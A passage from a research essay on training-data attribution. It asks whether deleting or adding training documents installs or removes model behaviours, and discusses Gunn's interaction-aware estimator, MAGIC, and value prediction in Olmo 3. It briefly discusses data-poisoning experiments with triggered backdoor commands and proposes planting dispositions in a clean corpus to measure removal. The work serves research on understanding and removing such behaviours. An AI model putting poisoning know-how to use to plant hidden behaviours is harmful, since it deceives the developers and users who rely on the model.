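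A trigger also does not guarantee that a behavior is easy to install. The agent's unwanted command had a trigger, but 250 documents were not enough to install it. The false answers had no trigger, but they concerned a narrow set of questions and were easy to remove. How much ordinary data supports a behavior seems to matter more than whether it has a trigger.

Luo and colleagues' refusal experiment comes closest to testing whether adding and deleting are mirror operations, because they both deleted examples and counted the same examples twice. On WildJailbreak, where the baseline score was 0.792, deleting the examples that should have supported refusal gave a score of 0.784 and doubling their weight gave 0.779, so neither had much effect. Large changes came only when they introduced new responses. Poisoning experiments also introduce new content, so comparing them with deletion means comparing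 the effect of new content with the effect of changing the amount of existing content.

A fair test would use a disposition that ordinary data does not already teach. Researchers could plant it in a clean corpus to find the smallest number of documents that installs it, then plant 2, 10 and 100 times as many and measure how many must be deleted to remove it each time. If surplus support is the main obstacle to removal, few deletions should be needed at the minimum, and the number should rise steeply as documents are added. Repeating the test with a trigger added to the same disposition would show how much the trigger matters. For habits such as presenting both sides, nobody knows the minimum number of documents, and it would be hard to measure in a corpus where coding problems alone can produce the habit.

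### Predicting a deletion without retraining

Such tests would require a lot of retraining. Several methods are meant to predict what a model would have done without certain data. Most estimate each document's effect separately and add the effects together.

Adding up the effects of single deletions can give a badly wrong estimate when documents are redundant. Suppose a behavior needs 250 documents and the corpus contains 1,000. Deleting any one of them changes nothing, so the sum predicts that deleting all 1,000 will also change nothing, when in fact the behavior would disappear. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) warns more generally that additive estimates may work for random deletions but fail when someone removes many closely related examples.

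Gunn's alternative also takes account of interactions between documents. Let *wᵢ* be 1 if document *i* is deleted and 0 if it is kept. The measured behavior can then be written as

$$
f(w) = f(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} b_{ij} w_i w_j + \cdots
$$

where *f*(0) is the result with all the data. An additive method stops after the terms *aᵢ*. The terms *bᵢⱼ* describe how the effect of deleting one document depends on deleting another, and later terms involve larger groups. Even a set of 25,000 examples has about 312 million pairs, so Gunn's method never calculates the terms individually. Instead, it repeats training with small random changes to all the weights at once and stores how the parameters respond. From these records, it can estimate the effect of deleting any chosen set on any chosen measure of behavior.

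The method's error has a proven limit if the later terms shrink quickly enough, a condition Gunn calls stability. So far, the evidence that real training meets this condition comes from a tiny language model trained on a list of names. Gunn predicted how well the model would handle the name "max" if it were trained without the 18 names that contain an "x". Including interactions made the prediction more accurate than the additive estimate. The prediction used 500 random changes, each requiring its own pass through training, so the method is worthwhile only if researchers want to ask many questions about the same model. It might also fail for a behavior with far more support than it needs, because the first few terms describe what happens near the full dataset, where deletions have almost no effect on such a behavior.

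Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, which calculates the additive terms exactly, could help explain the failed deletions in Olmo 3. Researchers could measure the probability of "your feelings are valid" after a set of suitable messages and calculate how much each of the 25,000 examples affects it. If removing the 2,500 most influential examples had a large predicted effect, the original rankings probably chose the wrong ones. A small predicted effect would suggest redundancy or a default learned elsewhere. Researchers could check the prediction by retraining without those 2,500 examples.

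Because exact scores apply to only one training run, researchers would need to repeat the calculation with several seeds. Yu and colleagues warn that chance differences between runs also make retraining an unreliable standard for judging attribution methods. MAGIC requires training in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects. To achieve this, developers may have to modify their usual procedure or start the calculation after a few hundred updates, which would leave out the influence of earlier data.

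It may be possible to predict changes in broad dispositions with much less compute. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, examines how the values expressed by Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model changed during post-training. Safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during preference tuning. The paper predicts the changes from preference tuning without running it, by comparing the model's activations on the preference data with directions that represent values. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

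This method predicts the effect of a whole dataset, but one could apply it before and after a proposed deletion. If the prediction hardly changed after removing the examples most associated with a value, the remaining data would probably still teach that value. The correlation shows only that the method ranks changes in values fairly well, so measuring the size of a deletion's effect would still require retraining.
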